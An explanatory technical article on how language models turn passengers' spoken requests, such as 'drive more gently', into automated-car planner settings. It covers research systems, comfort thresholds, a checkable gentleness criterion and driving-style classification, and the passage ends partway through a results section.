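# How language models turn passenger requests such as "drive more gently" into driving behaviour

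## How a passenger's words can reach a car's planner

In an automated car, the planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Engineers normally set the planner's driving style in advance, and a passenger who finds the ride too rough can at best pick another driving mode from a menu. Since 2023, researchers have been trying out systems in which the passenger says "please drive more gently" and a large language model turns the request into input the car's software can use.

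A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. *Large Language Models for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Li, Katsumata and colleagues, 2024) describes its output as a probability distribution over the next token, so the model produces sentences, lists of numbers and computer programs alike one token at a time. Multimodal versions also accept images and other sensor data. Language models are attractive for driving because they have a good deal of common sense about people and traffic, which recordings of driving alone do not supply. However, they have no built-in connection to a car's controls, so engineers have to build one.

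### From the microphone to the brakes

*LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes every step from spoken request to driving behaviour on a real car, a 2019 Lexus fitted for computer control and running a system called Talk2Drive. When a passenger asks, "Could you drive more conservatively?", a speech recogniser called Whisper turns the request into text. Talk2Drive sends the text over a mobile network to GPT-4, a language model on remote servers, with a short description of the situation. In the paper's example, the car is moving at 40 km/h behind a vehicle moving at 38 km/h, the speed limit is 60 km/h and the weather is sunny. GPT-4 also receives a standing instruction that lists which driving functions are switched on and gives sample responses to complaints such as "You drive too aggressively."

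GPT-4 answers with a line of reasoning (reduce speed, stay in the lane) and a short command that sets the velocity to 40, the look-ahead distance to 12 and the look-ahead ratio to 2.0. Look-ahead distance is how far along the path the steering software aims; a longer one usually gives smoother steering. The system checks the command's format and values, and the car's computer then passes it to Autoware, an open-source driving package that drives the car.

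GPT-4's reasoning calls for a lower speed, but its command sets the velocity to 40 when the car is already travelling at 40 km/h. The examples are simplified and may not come from one run, and the command has no unit. Taken at face value, though, they show GPT-4 interpreting the request correctly and issuing a setting that would have left the car's speed unchanged. Understanding a request does not guarantee that the model will change a setting, or that a changed setting will alter the ride.

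### What the planner decides

The planner produces a trajectory, a path with a speed for every point along it. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the trajectory usually covers 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, or roughly a hundred future positions, each with a velocity and acceleration. To compute them, the planner needs a map, the detected vehicles and pedestrians, the state of the traffic lights, the car's own motion and a maximum speed. In this design, some modules handle lane changes, junctions and stop lines, while others determine the exact shape of the path and the speed along it. A separate stage checks the resulting trajectory for collisions and comfort.

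A second program, the controller, makes the car follow the trajectory. Autoware's *Control component design* explains that the controller computes, for example, a steering angle and a target speed. Autoware's *Control* page shows these commands going to the vehicle interface, and from there they reach the steering, motor and brakes. The passenger feels only what the steering, motor and brakes do, but most of what makes a ride rough or smooth comes from earlier steps.

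Speed, acceleration and jerk are enough to describe that roughness. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, measured in metres per second squared (m/s²). Braking counts as negative acceleration, and taking a bend fast produces sideways acceleration. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. If two drivers both brake at 3 m/s², but one eases onto the pedal and the other stamps on it, the second produces far more jerk, which passengers feel as a jolt.

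The other two quantities concern the vehicle ahead:

- headway = gap ÷ own speed
- time to collision = gap ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

Headway is the time the car would need, at its present speed, to reach the place where the vehicle ahead is now. Time to collision is the time until the two would collide if both kept their speeds, and it is defined only while the car is closing the gap. If the Lexus is doing 40 km/h, 20 metres behind the vehicle doing 38 km/h, its headway is 1.8 seconds and its time to collision is 36 seconds. If the vehicle ahead slows to 20 km/h with the gap still at 20 metres, the headway stays at 1.8 seconds but the time to collision drops to 3.6 seconds. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) labels an action dangerous when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, the threshold that a US Federal Highway Administration traffic-safety model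 uses to count a conflict.

Many planners choose a trajectory by minimising a cost function, a formula written by engineers that adds up penalties. The cost function in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) penalises straying from the reference path, missing the desired speed, steering sharply, accelerating or braking hard, and risking a collision. Each penalty has a weight that sets how much it counts. With a heavier weight on acceleration, the planner will keep the car below the desired speed for longer to avoid accelerating hard. The weights therefore largely determine the driving style. Engineers usually tune them beforehand and keep them fixed while the car is driving.

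In model predictive control (MPC), the planner works out the best course for a short period ahead, the car carries out only the first step, and the planner starts again from the new situation. The car can therefore abandon a plan that is no longer suitable, for example because a pedestrian has stepped out. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use a variant that tries out many randomly varied sequences of steering and acceleration, predicts where each would lead, and averages them, giving the best-scoring sequences the most weight.

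### Two speeds of operation

The language model is kept separate from the planner because the planner constantly replans. According to Autoware's *task scheduling* guidelines, many of its planning and control programs run their main logic on a timer at a fixed rate. On the Lexus, GPT-4 took roughly 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to respond, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 13 to 20 metres. In *LLM4AD*, Cui and colleagues consider this delay acceptable for a request about driving style but entirely unsuitable for emergency braking.

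In the usual arrangement, the planner runs many times a second, while the language model runs only when someone speaks. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues separate the two in this way, although their language model also runs when the car enters a new kind of scenario. With this separation, a slow answer from the language model delays only the change in driving style.

*LLM4AD* describes a simulated failure that shows the risk of using a language model's single assessment of the scene in place of a planner. The command was to start driving. A stationary vehicle stood 6.8 metres ahead, but the language model's code held the car back only if such a vehicle was closer than 5 metres. The code therefore allowed the car to set off towards it, and the model did not reassess the scene as the gap closed.

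Faster models weaken the argument from delay. Qu and colleagues use Jev, a model that picks among predefined answers instead of writing text, and each call takes about 0.13 seconds. Jev interprets the request "Please drive gently, I get carsick easily" once, when the passenger speaks, and then chooses every half second whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. GPT-6-luna, a model that reasons in text, needed about 1.5 seconds to interpret a command and 2.2 seconds for each driving decision.

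In simulated highway merging, the gentle request lowered the car's mean speed from 19.2 to 12.0 metres per second. Jev could change only the target speed, in steps of 5 metres per second, and the simulator controlled how the car reached it, so "gently" mostly meant "slowly". The experiment did not include a real vehicle, and the simulated cars still collided in 2.4% of runs, counted per car and episode. It shows that a language-based model can keep pace with a half-second decision cycle, but it does not weaken the case for a separate controller underneath.

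### Where the words enter

Researchers have connected language to driving in three main places. The most cautious choice is the planner's settings. The language model returns new weights, a lower maximum speed or a longer following distance, and the planner otherwise works as before. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues do this, and *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to combine a language model with model predictive control (MPC). The passenger can get only what the settings allow, so a request can't directly reduce jerk if no setting governs it.

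The language model can instead write a short program, called a language-model program, which the car's software runs. Unlike a list of numbers, a program can express conditions and sequences, such as waiting for a gap, moving over and then slowing down. It can also go wrong in more ways, as the car with the 5-metre rule shows.

The remaining route has no separate planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one neural network that takes camera images and text, including the passenger's request, and outputs driving actions or a path. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenEMMA, a model that predicts a path from images and a written prompt. Passenger instructions changed the predicted path, and the effect depended on how clearly they were phrased. With this approach, nobody has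 to decide beforehand which setting "gently" corresponds to, but engineers also have no weight or limit to inspect afterwards. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues object that such models often lack explicit guarantees of stability and safety.

Real systems don't fit neatly into these categories. The command on the Lexus was technically a program, but it only changed settings. In other experiments, including Jev's, the language-based model does part of the planner's job by choosing each manoeuvre from a short list.

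### Recorded drives and running ones

Researchers test these systems in two ways, and the results mean different things. In an open-loop test, the system receives a recorded scene and predicts a path, and a program compares that path with the one the human driver took. The predicted path never moves the car, so if it drifts a little to the left, the next image still comes from the centre of the lane, and the other drivers never react. A system that obeys "more gently" may also score lower, because its path will differ from the recording unless the recorded driver was already driving that way.

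In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. If it brakes late, for example, it is closer to the car in front when it makes its next decision. Cui and colleagues point out in *LLM4AD* that driving datasets with added language do not include this kind of validation, and that good results in simulation may not carry over to real roads.

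Some tests fall between open and closed loop. Qu and colleagues also replayed real motorway traffic in which each recorded vehicle followed its recording until the automated car got too close in front of it, at which point a standard car-following formula took over. Even a closed-loop test can make a system look better than it is. Qu and colleagues' simulation pauses for every decision, so a model that needs two seconds isn't penalised for the delay, whereas traffic on a real road would keep moving.

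### From pointing at objects to asking for a manner of driving

Work on spoken commands for automated cars is older than the current language models, but it began with commands that refer to visible objects rather than requests about driving style. *Talk2Car* (Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues, 2019) collected 11,959 written commands for 850 street videos. Paid workers watched a 20-second clip, stopped it at a moment they found interesting, selected an object in the picture and typed a command that referred to it, such as "After that man in the blue top has passed, turn left".

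Deruyttere and colleagues divided the execution of a command into two steps, connecting the words to the scene and then planning the drive. They dealt only with the first, so the computer's task was to find the man mentioned in the command. This is visual grounding, where grounding means linking words to objects or quantities that the car can act on. "Drive more gently" doesn't fit in a dataset built for this task because it doesn't refer to anything visible in the scene.

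With general-purpose language models, a passenger's request no longer had to refer to an object. In September 2023, *Drive as You Speak* (2023) proposed a framework in which a language model would reason from a passenger's wishes and information from the car's other modules to a driving decision. The paper gave a worked example of overtaking but did not report a road test. A month later, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested a similar design in a closed loop in *Receive, Reason, and React*. GPT-4 drove a car in HighwayEnv, a simple traffic simulator, by repeatedly choosing one of five actions: move left, move right, carry on, speed up by 2 metres per second, or slow down by 2 metres per second. In a merging scene, the researchers compared driving under two spoken style requests with driving under no request.

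| Request | Mean acceleration, ignoring sign (m/s²) | Top speed (m/s) | Smallest gap ahead (m) | Time taken (s) | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drive more aggressively" | 3.10 | 34.77 | 7.17 | 24.33 | 6 |
| No request | 1.41 | 27.43 | 24.01 | 34.20 | 2 |
| "Drive more conservatively" | 0.18 | 20.00 | 39.14 | 46.20 | 1 |

Every figure moved substantially in the expected direction. The table gives one value per condition and no measure of spread, so it shows that words can change the driving but provides little evidence of how reliably they do. The aggressive drive is also alarming. If the smallest gap occurred near top speed, the headway was about 0.2 seconds, which is too short to react.

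In the conservative drive, the car accelerated less than it did with no request, kept a lower top speed, left a larger gap, changed lanes once instead of twice and took 12 seconds longer. But a carsick passenger might have wanted only softer braking, and the experiment did not measure jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

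## What "more gently" can mean in measurable terms

The request "drive more gently" gives the planner little more than a direction of change. It doesn't specify which quantity should change, by how much, for how long, or with what exceptions. If the passenger doesn't settle these, the language model or the engineer who wrote its instructions must do so before the car can act, and the passenger may never learn what was chosen.

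### Four open questions

A request to drive "more gently" could refer to braking, jerk, sideways acceleration in bends, headway or speed. Each can change without the others, so a car that brakes softly may still take bends fast. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied which quantities matter most to riders. In a moving simulator, 24 people rode along a British road under three automated driving styles and rated the comfort of each stretch from −5 to +5. Sideways acceleration reduced comfort the most. When its peak was one standard deviation higher, comfort was 0.93 points lower. Acceleration along the road had no clear effect, but the route was full of bends and had no sudden stops, so the study could not show how much riders mind hard braking. The ranking could well be different in a city with a traffic light every 200 metres.

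How much to reduce braking depends partly on the distance available. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*² ÷ 2*a* to stop. From 20 m/s (72 km/h), it needs 67 metres at 3 m/s² and 133 metres at 1.5 m/s², so a gentler stop must begin earlier. If an engineer halves the braking limit and changes nothing else, the car will either overshoot the stop line or break the limit in the last few metres. Limiting jerk adds distance because the car has to build up and release its braking gradually. With jerk held to 0.9 m/s³, the 133 metres become 150.

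A longer headway gives the car room to brake more softly later, although the passenger feels no force from the wider gap itself. At 20 m/s, raising headway from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds widens the gap from 30 to 50 metres. If the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 3 m/s² and the car responds at once, the car must brake at 2.1 m/s² or more to avoid a collision from 30 metres behind, and at 1.7 m/s² or more from 50 metres.

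How long the car should drive more gently depends on why the passenger made the request. Someone jolted by a row of speed bumps may mean the next hundred metres, someone who feels sick probably means the rest of the trip, and a daily commuter may mean every trip from now on.

A limit on braking needs exceptions. A passenger who asks for a gentle ride still wants the car to brake hard for a child in the road. Less dramatic cases are easier to miss. If a traffic light turns amber when the car is 100 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s, stopping at the line requires braking at 2 m/s², which a car held strictly to 1.5 m/s² can't do.

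### Gentle, slow, safe and cautious

Several of the systems described earlier responded to a request for gentler or more conservative driving mainly by lowering the speed, though to quite different values. But a passenger feels acceleration and jerk, and a car travelling at a steady 30 m/s on a straight motorway produces almost none of either. *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (Bae, Moon and colleagues, 2020) describes a passenger's comfort preference with limits on acceleration and jerk, both along the road and sideways, but not on speed.

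A slow drive can also be rough. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, first reported the simulator experiment described above. Two of its three styles were replays of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a machine-learning controller that slowed down and sped up in much the same places as the defensive driver, but changed speed more often and more sharply. The odds of a high comfort rating were about seven times greater for the defensive replay than for this controller. In the overall ratings, the controller did no better than the aggressive replay, which was faster. Speed alone can't explain the controller's low ratings, but the researchers compared the speed curves only by eye, so they did not establish that the fluctuations were the cause.

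A setting labelled "gentle" may not be gentler on every measure. *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles* (Su and Jia, 2025) used a simulator with 20 participants, in which the "Gentle" style cruised more slowly than "Normal" but changed lanes and turned more quickly.

In bends, driving more gently does mean driving more slowly. Sideways acceleration is speed squared divided by the radius of the bend, so a bend with a 200-metre radius produces 2 m/s² at 20 m/s and about 1 m/s² at 14 m/s. If the car keeps to its lane, slowing down is practically the only way to reduce this acceleration.

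Safety is also separate from comfort. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied driving programs that learn by trial and error in simulators. Without comfort limits, these programs learned to avoid collisions by braking and swerving at the last moment, which raised their safety scores but would be unacceptable to anyone on board. The researchers added a step that calculates, every tenth of a second, which accelerations and steering movements would keep the car's actual motion within comfort limits, and lets the program choose only among those. Comfort violations fell below 1%.

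Driving can also be gentle but unsafe. For example, a car joins a motorway at 20 m/s, 40 metres ahead of a vehicle doing 30 m/s, and accelerates at a comfortable 1 m/s². It needs 10 seconds to reach 30 m/s, and in that time the vehicle behind would gain 50 metres on it, so the two collide unless the other driver brakes or changes lane. Accelerating harder, at 2 m/s², would leave a gap of 15 metres, which is still tight.

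Cautious driving leaves a margin for things that may not happen, and it can be jerky. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, give two examples of defensive driving: keeping a large distance from the car ahead, and braking quickly when someone tries to merge in front. The second is cautious but hardly gentle. Driving can also be smooth without being cautious, as when a car follows 15 metres behind another at 20 m/s and the car in front keeps its speed.

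### Gentler than what?

Linguists call "gentle" a gradable word, like "tall" or "warm", because things can be more or less gentle. A gentle ride meets some standard for rides of its kind, while "more gently" compares a ride with a baseline ride, which the speaker seldom specifies. On the usual analysis, a ride meets the request if it is gentler than the baseline by any amount. But gentleness has several components, so when a ride becomes gentler in its braking and rougher in its bends, there is no clear answer to whether it is gentler overall.

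In practice, the change has to be large enough for the passenger to feel. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which the smallest noticeable difference in jerk was 0.53 m/s³ on average. A car that lowers its jerk by only 0.2 m/s³ has technically obeyed, but the passenger will probably think it ignored the request.

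"More gently" has at least three plausible baselines: the last minute of driving, the car's default style, and what this passenger is used to. Suppose the car has just braked at 3 m/s² for a cyclist, its default style brakes at up to 2 m/s², and the passenger usually rides in cars that brake at 1.2 m/s². A planner that softens braking by a quarter would brake at 2.25, 1.5 or 0.9 m/s², depending on the baseline, and the first of these is still harsher than the default.

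Most passengers probably mean more gently than the last minute of driving, but on an empty motorway that minute may contain no braking to compare with. The choice of baseline also matters when the passenger repeats the request, because a second "more gently" softens the ride further if the baseline is the last minute but changes nothing if it is the default.

A passenger who says "more gently" makes a comparison without giving a reference point. Researchers who study comfort have to deal with the same problem. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023), 23 people sat in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and rated how uncomfortable each of 136 short movements was. The researchers first played an average movement and told participants to rate it 100, so that one twice as uncomfortable would be 200. Afterwards each participant matched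 numbers on their own scale to words from "excellent" to "terrible", which turned the comparisons into absolute judgements.

### Do passengers want the car to drive as they do?

A car could record how the passenger drives when at the wheel and use that as its baseline. Basu and colleagues tested whether people want to be driven the way they drive, in a study of 15 students. Each student drove a simulator and later rode through some of the same situations in four styles: their own (disguised), another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own.

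The participants didn't realise this. In each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% had misidentified their own style. So a passenger who asks a car to "drive like me" might dislike the result. The sample was small and young. Because the simulator did not move, the experiment is better evidence about following distances and speeds than about jerk, which participants could not feel.

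In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) asked 103 people only about speed. In an online questionnaire, participants read short descriptions of drives and gave the speed at which they would drive and the speed they would want from an automated car. On average, they wanted the automated car to go slightly slower than they would in every condition tested, for example 114 rather than 118 km/h on motorways. By the researchers' formula, people with the lowest trust in automated cars wanted about 8 km/h less than their own speed, while those with the highest trust wanted practically the same speed. However, trust explained only about 15% of the variation, and participants only imagined the rides. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* also reports that people who trusted such cars wanted one that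 matched their own driving.

Weather made a bigger difference than trust. Heavy rain lowered the motorway speed people preferred in the automated car from 125 to 104 km/h, so a baseline speed recorded on a dry day would be too high in heavy rain.

The two analyses of the British simulator experiment suggest that people don't want to be driven exactly as they drive. Riders were more comfortable when the car's speed was closer to their own, but less comfortable when its sideways jerk was closer to theirs. The 11 participants who scored higher on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive replay about as close to their own driving as the defensive one, but still found the defensive one more comfortable.

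### Measured comfort thresholds

If the passenger's own driving is an unreliable guide, comfort ratings offer another. De Winkel and colleagues used such ratings to calculate the strongest forward acceleration people would call good (0.89 m/s²), so-so (1.23 m/s²) or bad (1.89 m/s²). People called anything above 2.12 m/s² terrible. The limits were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward movements, which begin with the same push as braking, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways ones. The researchers suggest the upper end of "so-so" as the acceptable limit, which is roughly 1.2 m/s² forward, 1.1 backward and 1.0 sideways.

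By this scale the softer stop in the earlier example, at 1.5 m/s², is gentler than one at 3 m/s² but still bad. People with their eyes open may be more tolerant, since they can see a stop coming. Horn and colleagues drove 36 people round a test track in a real automated car that slowed down in three ways:

| Way of slowing | First jerk (m/s³) | Second jerk (m/s³) | Peak braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
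| One step | 0.6 | none | 1.0 |
| Softer two-step | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Harder two-step | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

In both two-step versions, modelled on a professional chauffeur, the car slowed lightly for two seconds before braking more firmly. Riders rated all three braking styles above 6 out of 7 for comfort on average, so even braking at 1.5 m/s² was acceptable. In interviews, though, they described the softer two-step version as gentle and calm, and the harder one more often as sporty and jerky. When riders watched the road, they ranked the softer version first significantly more often than the harder one, but not significantly more often than the one-step version.

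A car can evidently brake too gently, at least for a passenger who hasn't asked for gentleness. Some riders wanted brisker braking at the stop sign so that they could get going again. Horn and colleagues describe an earlier track experiment in which people found a stop with a peak deceleration of 0.81 m/s² less pleasant than one that peaked at 1.35 m/s², and thought the gentler stop began too soon.

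Researchers agree much less about jerk. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 0.9 m/s³ as a pass-or-fail limit. The softer two-step stop, which riders liked at least as well as the others, would fail because its first jerk is 1.0 m/s³. Older public transport research summarised by de Winkel and colleagues puts the limit between 0.6 and 2.9 m/s³. In their own experiment, more jerk went with slightly *less* discomfort on average, although six of the 23 participants showed the opposite pattern. For a given peak acceleration, a higher jerk meant a shorter movement, and some people said the briefest jolts were over too quickly to bother them. A jerk limit therefore needs a stated duration, or at least a stated smoothing method, because smoothing the recording removes short peaks.

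### A criterion that a program can check

A checkable criterion is a condition on the car's recorded motion that a program can mark as met or not met. The example below resolves all four open questions for a car with a fairly brisk default style, whose default figures are invented. The limits on acceleration and jerk are based on the experiments above, and the jerk limit is high enough to allow the softer two-step stop. The remaining figures are judgement calls.

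| Quantity | Default style | After "drive more gently" |
|---|---|---|
| Braking and forward acceleration | up to 3.0 m/s² | at most 1.0 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | up to 2.0 m/s² | at most 1.0 m/s² |
| Jerk in any direction, smoothed over 1 second | up to 2.5 m/s³ | at most 1.0 m/s³ |
| Headway when following | 1.5 s | at least 2.5 s |
| Speed on straight, open road | 20 m/s | within 5% of the default |

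The conditions apply from 15 seconds after the request until the trip ends or the passenger says otherwise. If the default style already meets an acceleration or jerk limit, the car must keep that measure at least a quarter below the default's peak, since otherwise it could pass without changing anything. When another vehicle cuts in, the car has 15 seconds to restore its headway.

The acceleration and jerk limits do not apply in an emergency, which means any situation where keeping to them would cause a collision with a vehicle ahead or behind, or take the car through a red light. They apply again five seconds after the danger has passed. The exception covers only emergencies that the car could not have prevented by acting gently as soon as its sensors could detect the hazard. Without that condition, a planner could brake late at every junction and the exception would apply each time.

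A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 210 metres to stop within these limits. If a light is already red 250 metres ahead and the car begins braking 210 metres from it, the car passes the test. If a child steps out 50 metres ahead, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, so the exception applies. If the car could see a stationary queue from 250 metres away but begins braking only 80 metres from it, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² and fails the test, even though the hard braking was necessary by then.

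The program has to check how the car moved, because a gentle command can still produce abrupt motion. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also judge comfort by the accelerations the car actually undergoes.

### "I'm late, but I get carsick"

This remark names no manner of driving, and its two halves pull in different directions. The criterion handles it badly, for two reasons.

The criterion has no term for the length of the trip. Each stop from 20 m/s takes about 7 seconds longer than in the default style, and pulling away again adds about the same, so ten stops add a little over two minutes. (If the light stays red, the slower approach adds no delay.) The longer headway makes the car arrive only one second later, unless other drivers keep moving into the gap. The passenger could make up some time on straight roads, where speed causes no discomfort. Over 10 kilometres, cruising at 22 m/s instead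 of 20 saves 45 seconds if the speed limit allows it. But the criterion requires speed to stay within 5% of the default, which rules out this increase, the one change that would save time without reducing comfort.

The other weakness is that meeting the comfort thresholds may not prevent carsickness. The thresholds come from people judging single movements, whereas motion sickness builds up over time from slow, repeated ones, roughly one every two to ten seconds. If a car surges slightly forward and back every five seconds, with acceleration peaks of 0.7 m/s², its jerk stays below 0.9 m/s³ and its speed varies by less than 3%. It meets every condition in the table, but the passenger may well be ill after half an hour.

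A better criterion for this passenger would replace the speed condition with the shortest trip that is legal and within the other limits, and add a limit on repeated slow changes of speed. The word "but" suggests that avoiding sickness should come first. But a passenger about to miss a flight may prefer ten unpleasant minutes, and the car can't detect that without prompting the passenger.

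## Sorting direct and indirect requests into driving styles

The simplest way to turn "drive more gently" into driving behaviour is to have the language model pick one of a few named driving styles, such as aggressive, normal or conservative. The planner then uses the settings that engineers have already listed for that style in a table, so the model never has to produce a number. Because the model picks from a fixed list, researchers can mark its answer right or wrong.

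Researchers were sorting passengers' requests before they used large language models to do it. Okur, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Interactions in Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded 30 passengers on rides through Richmond, British Columbia. The passengers treated the car as automated, although a human driver sat in front behind a screen, and a scavenger hunt gave them reasons to talk to it. Three people labelled each command with one of ten intents, including GoFaster and GoSlower, and the researchers kept the majority label. They added more commands collected online and trained small neural networks on the combined set. The best network scored 0.90 for GoFaster and 0.88 for GoSlower on the F1 scale, where 1 means it found every such command with no false alarms.

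GoSlower covers only speed, whereas one named style can change many settings at once.

### Direct requests and hints

A direct request names the wanted driving, as in "drive faster". An indirect request is a remark from which the listener has to infer it, such as "I'm feeling dizzy". For their tests on the Lexus, Cui and colleagues took a finer scale from linguistics and asked seven drivers to make up commands and sort them into three levels:

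| Level | Kind of request | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Direct, or a polite question that everyone understands as a request | "You should drive slower." "Can you drive faster?" |
| II | Strong hint, which comments on the present driving | "You are driving too conservatively." |
| III | Mild hint, which mentions only a circumstance | "I feel a bit motion-sick right now." |

A strong hint is fairly easy to interpret because the listener only has to reverse the complaint. Interpreting a mild hint requires some knowledge about people, so a language model should do it better than a list of keywords.

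*On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) also uses three levels, but its top level includes complex conditions as well as implied meanings, so a long but direct instruction could count as level 3. Accuracy on "difficult" or "implicit" requests is therefore hard to compare between papers.

Some hints suggest two conflicting styles. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) gives the example of an anxious passenger travelling to hospital with an infant after a family accident. The paper's system records high urgency, a preference for comfort and a low tolerance for risk, then sets the driving objective to "Conservative". A system that considered only urgency would have chosen the opposite. In an example record from Cui and colleagues' system, the command is "I'm on my way to the urgent care" and the driver's later feedback is "A little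 bit too fast."

### From 425 lane changes to three styles

Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, derived their styles from simulated driving. They used Apollo, an open-source driving package, and CarMaker, which simulates the vehicle and the traffic. Apollo's planner optimises the path and the speed separately, each with its own cost function. Bi and colleagues varied twelve settings: eight weights in the cost functions, the limits on acceleration and braking, a safety margin around the car, and a limit on how steeply the path may cut across the lane.

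In every run, the car started at 126 km/h, about 70 metres behind traffic doing 80 km/h, and had to change lane. The researchers discarded settings if the planner failed or the car left the road. They report 488 runs in the text but 465 in the table, which is the sum of the table's 425 valid and 40 invalid runs.

They then sorted the 425 valid lane changes into three groups with K-means clustering. This method assigns each lane change to the nearest of three centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The distance to a centre depended on how long the lane change took (25% of the weight), on sideways acceleration, steering and the car's rate of turning (67% together), and on acceleration along the road (7%). This produced 97 aggressive, 175 normal and 153 conservative lane changes.

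The researchers fixed the number of clusters at three beforehand, so the clustering doesn't show that there are three natural driving styles. They also report that lane-change times differ significantly between the groups, which is to be expected because they used lane-change time to form them.

Finally, they picked three parameter sets from each group to serve as intensity levels 1, 2 and 3. Here are half of the settings for three of the nine sets:

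| Setting | Aggressive, level 1 | Normal, level 2 | Conservative, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on holding the desired speed | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Weight on acceleration along the road | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Weight on jerk along the road | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Limit on acceleration and braking (m/s²) | 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Weight on abrupt changes in the path's bend | 5,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Limit on metres sideways per metre forward | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

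Changing the limit in the last row probably has no effect on the ride on a motorway, because the planner can hardly come near it. A car that moves over by 3.5 metres in 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s travels only about 5 centimetres sideways per metre forward, and the strictest of the nine sets allows 40 centimetres.

### What the car did with each style

Bi and colleagues tested the nine sets on a simulated copy of an Austrian motorway with randomly placed traffic, one complete drive per set. The table shows the average duration of a lane change and the highest sideways acceleration.

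| Style | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.48 s, 3.54 m/s² | 3.38 s, 3.39 m/s² | 3.72 s, 3.37 m/s² |
| Normal | 3.77 s, 3.10 m/s² | 4.20 s, 3.00 m/s² | 4.45 s, 2.99 m/s² |
| Conservative | 5.17 s, 2.85 m/s² | 5.55 s, 2.64 m/s² | 6.17 s, 2.04 m/s² |

This is good evidence that the settings change the driving. The researchers chose the sets from a single manoeuvre, yet the lane changes still became steadily slower and softer from the first cell to the last on a different road with different traffic. A third measure, the squared sideways acceleration added up over the whole lane change, falls in the same order, from 17.6 to 2.5.

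However, level 3 is the mildest of the three aggressive levels, even though Bi and colleagues define a higher level as a stronger expression of the style. Chance differences in traffic probably do not fully explain this, since most of the settings for aggressive level 3 are also milder than those for level 1. If a program moved up a level whenever the passenger asked for more aggressive driving, lane changes would take 3.7 seconds instead of 2.5.

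The intensity score measures how far a lane change is from the average of all valid ones, based on standardised measurements, but not in which direction. This makes some sense for aggressive lane changes, because those furthest from the average should be the harshest. But in the normal group, a lane change somewhat brisker than average can get the same score as one somewhat gentler, and the "strongest" normal driving is the least typical.

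Neighbouring styles also differ little where they meet. Aggressive level 3 and normal level 1 differ by 0.05 seconds in duration, compared with 1.24 seconds between the two ends of the aggressive group. A passenger would hardly notice the change of style at that boundary but would probably feel a change from one end of the aggressive group to the other.

The conservative style may not be gentle enough for someone who feels sick. Its measured peak sideways acceleration of 2.04 m/s² is twice the 1.0 m/s² that riders in the comfort experiments described earlier would accept. The measured peak is probably the highest value of the whole drive, perhaps reached in a bend, because a smooth 3.5-metre move to the side over 6.2 seconds needs a peak of only about 0.6 m/s², which most people would find comfortable. The conservative settings also allow braking at 2.5 m/s², about twice the acceptable level.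 Because acceleration along the road had so little weight in the clustering, "conservative" mainly describes how the car changes lane. The three normal levels have identical speed settings, so switching between them doesn't soften the braking.

### Looking up similar requests

In Bi and colleagues' system, a language model reads the passenger's words and chooses a driving style. The researchers tested seven models, all small by current standards (4 to 31 billion parameters), first with instructions alone and then with retrieval, which looks up similar stored requests and adds them to the prompt.

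For retrieval, a separate small model converts every stored request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. When the passenger speaks, the same model converts the new request, and a search program finds the three stored requests with the closest lists. These go into the language model's prompt along with their correct styles. If a passenger says "My grandmother is in the back", the search might find a stored remark about an elderly passenger with the label "conservative". The stored requests are not tied to any particular passenger, whereas systems that remember individual passengers search each passenger's own history.

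Each test set contained 80 requests. The figures are averages over the seven models:

| Requests | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| Half direct, half indirect | 85.5% | 91.6% |
| Indirect | 71.8% | 82.0% |

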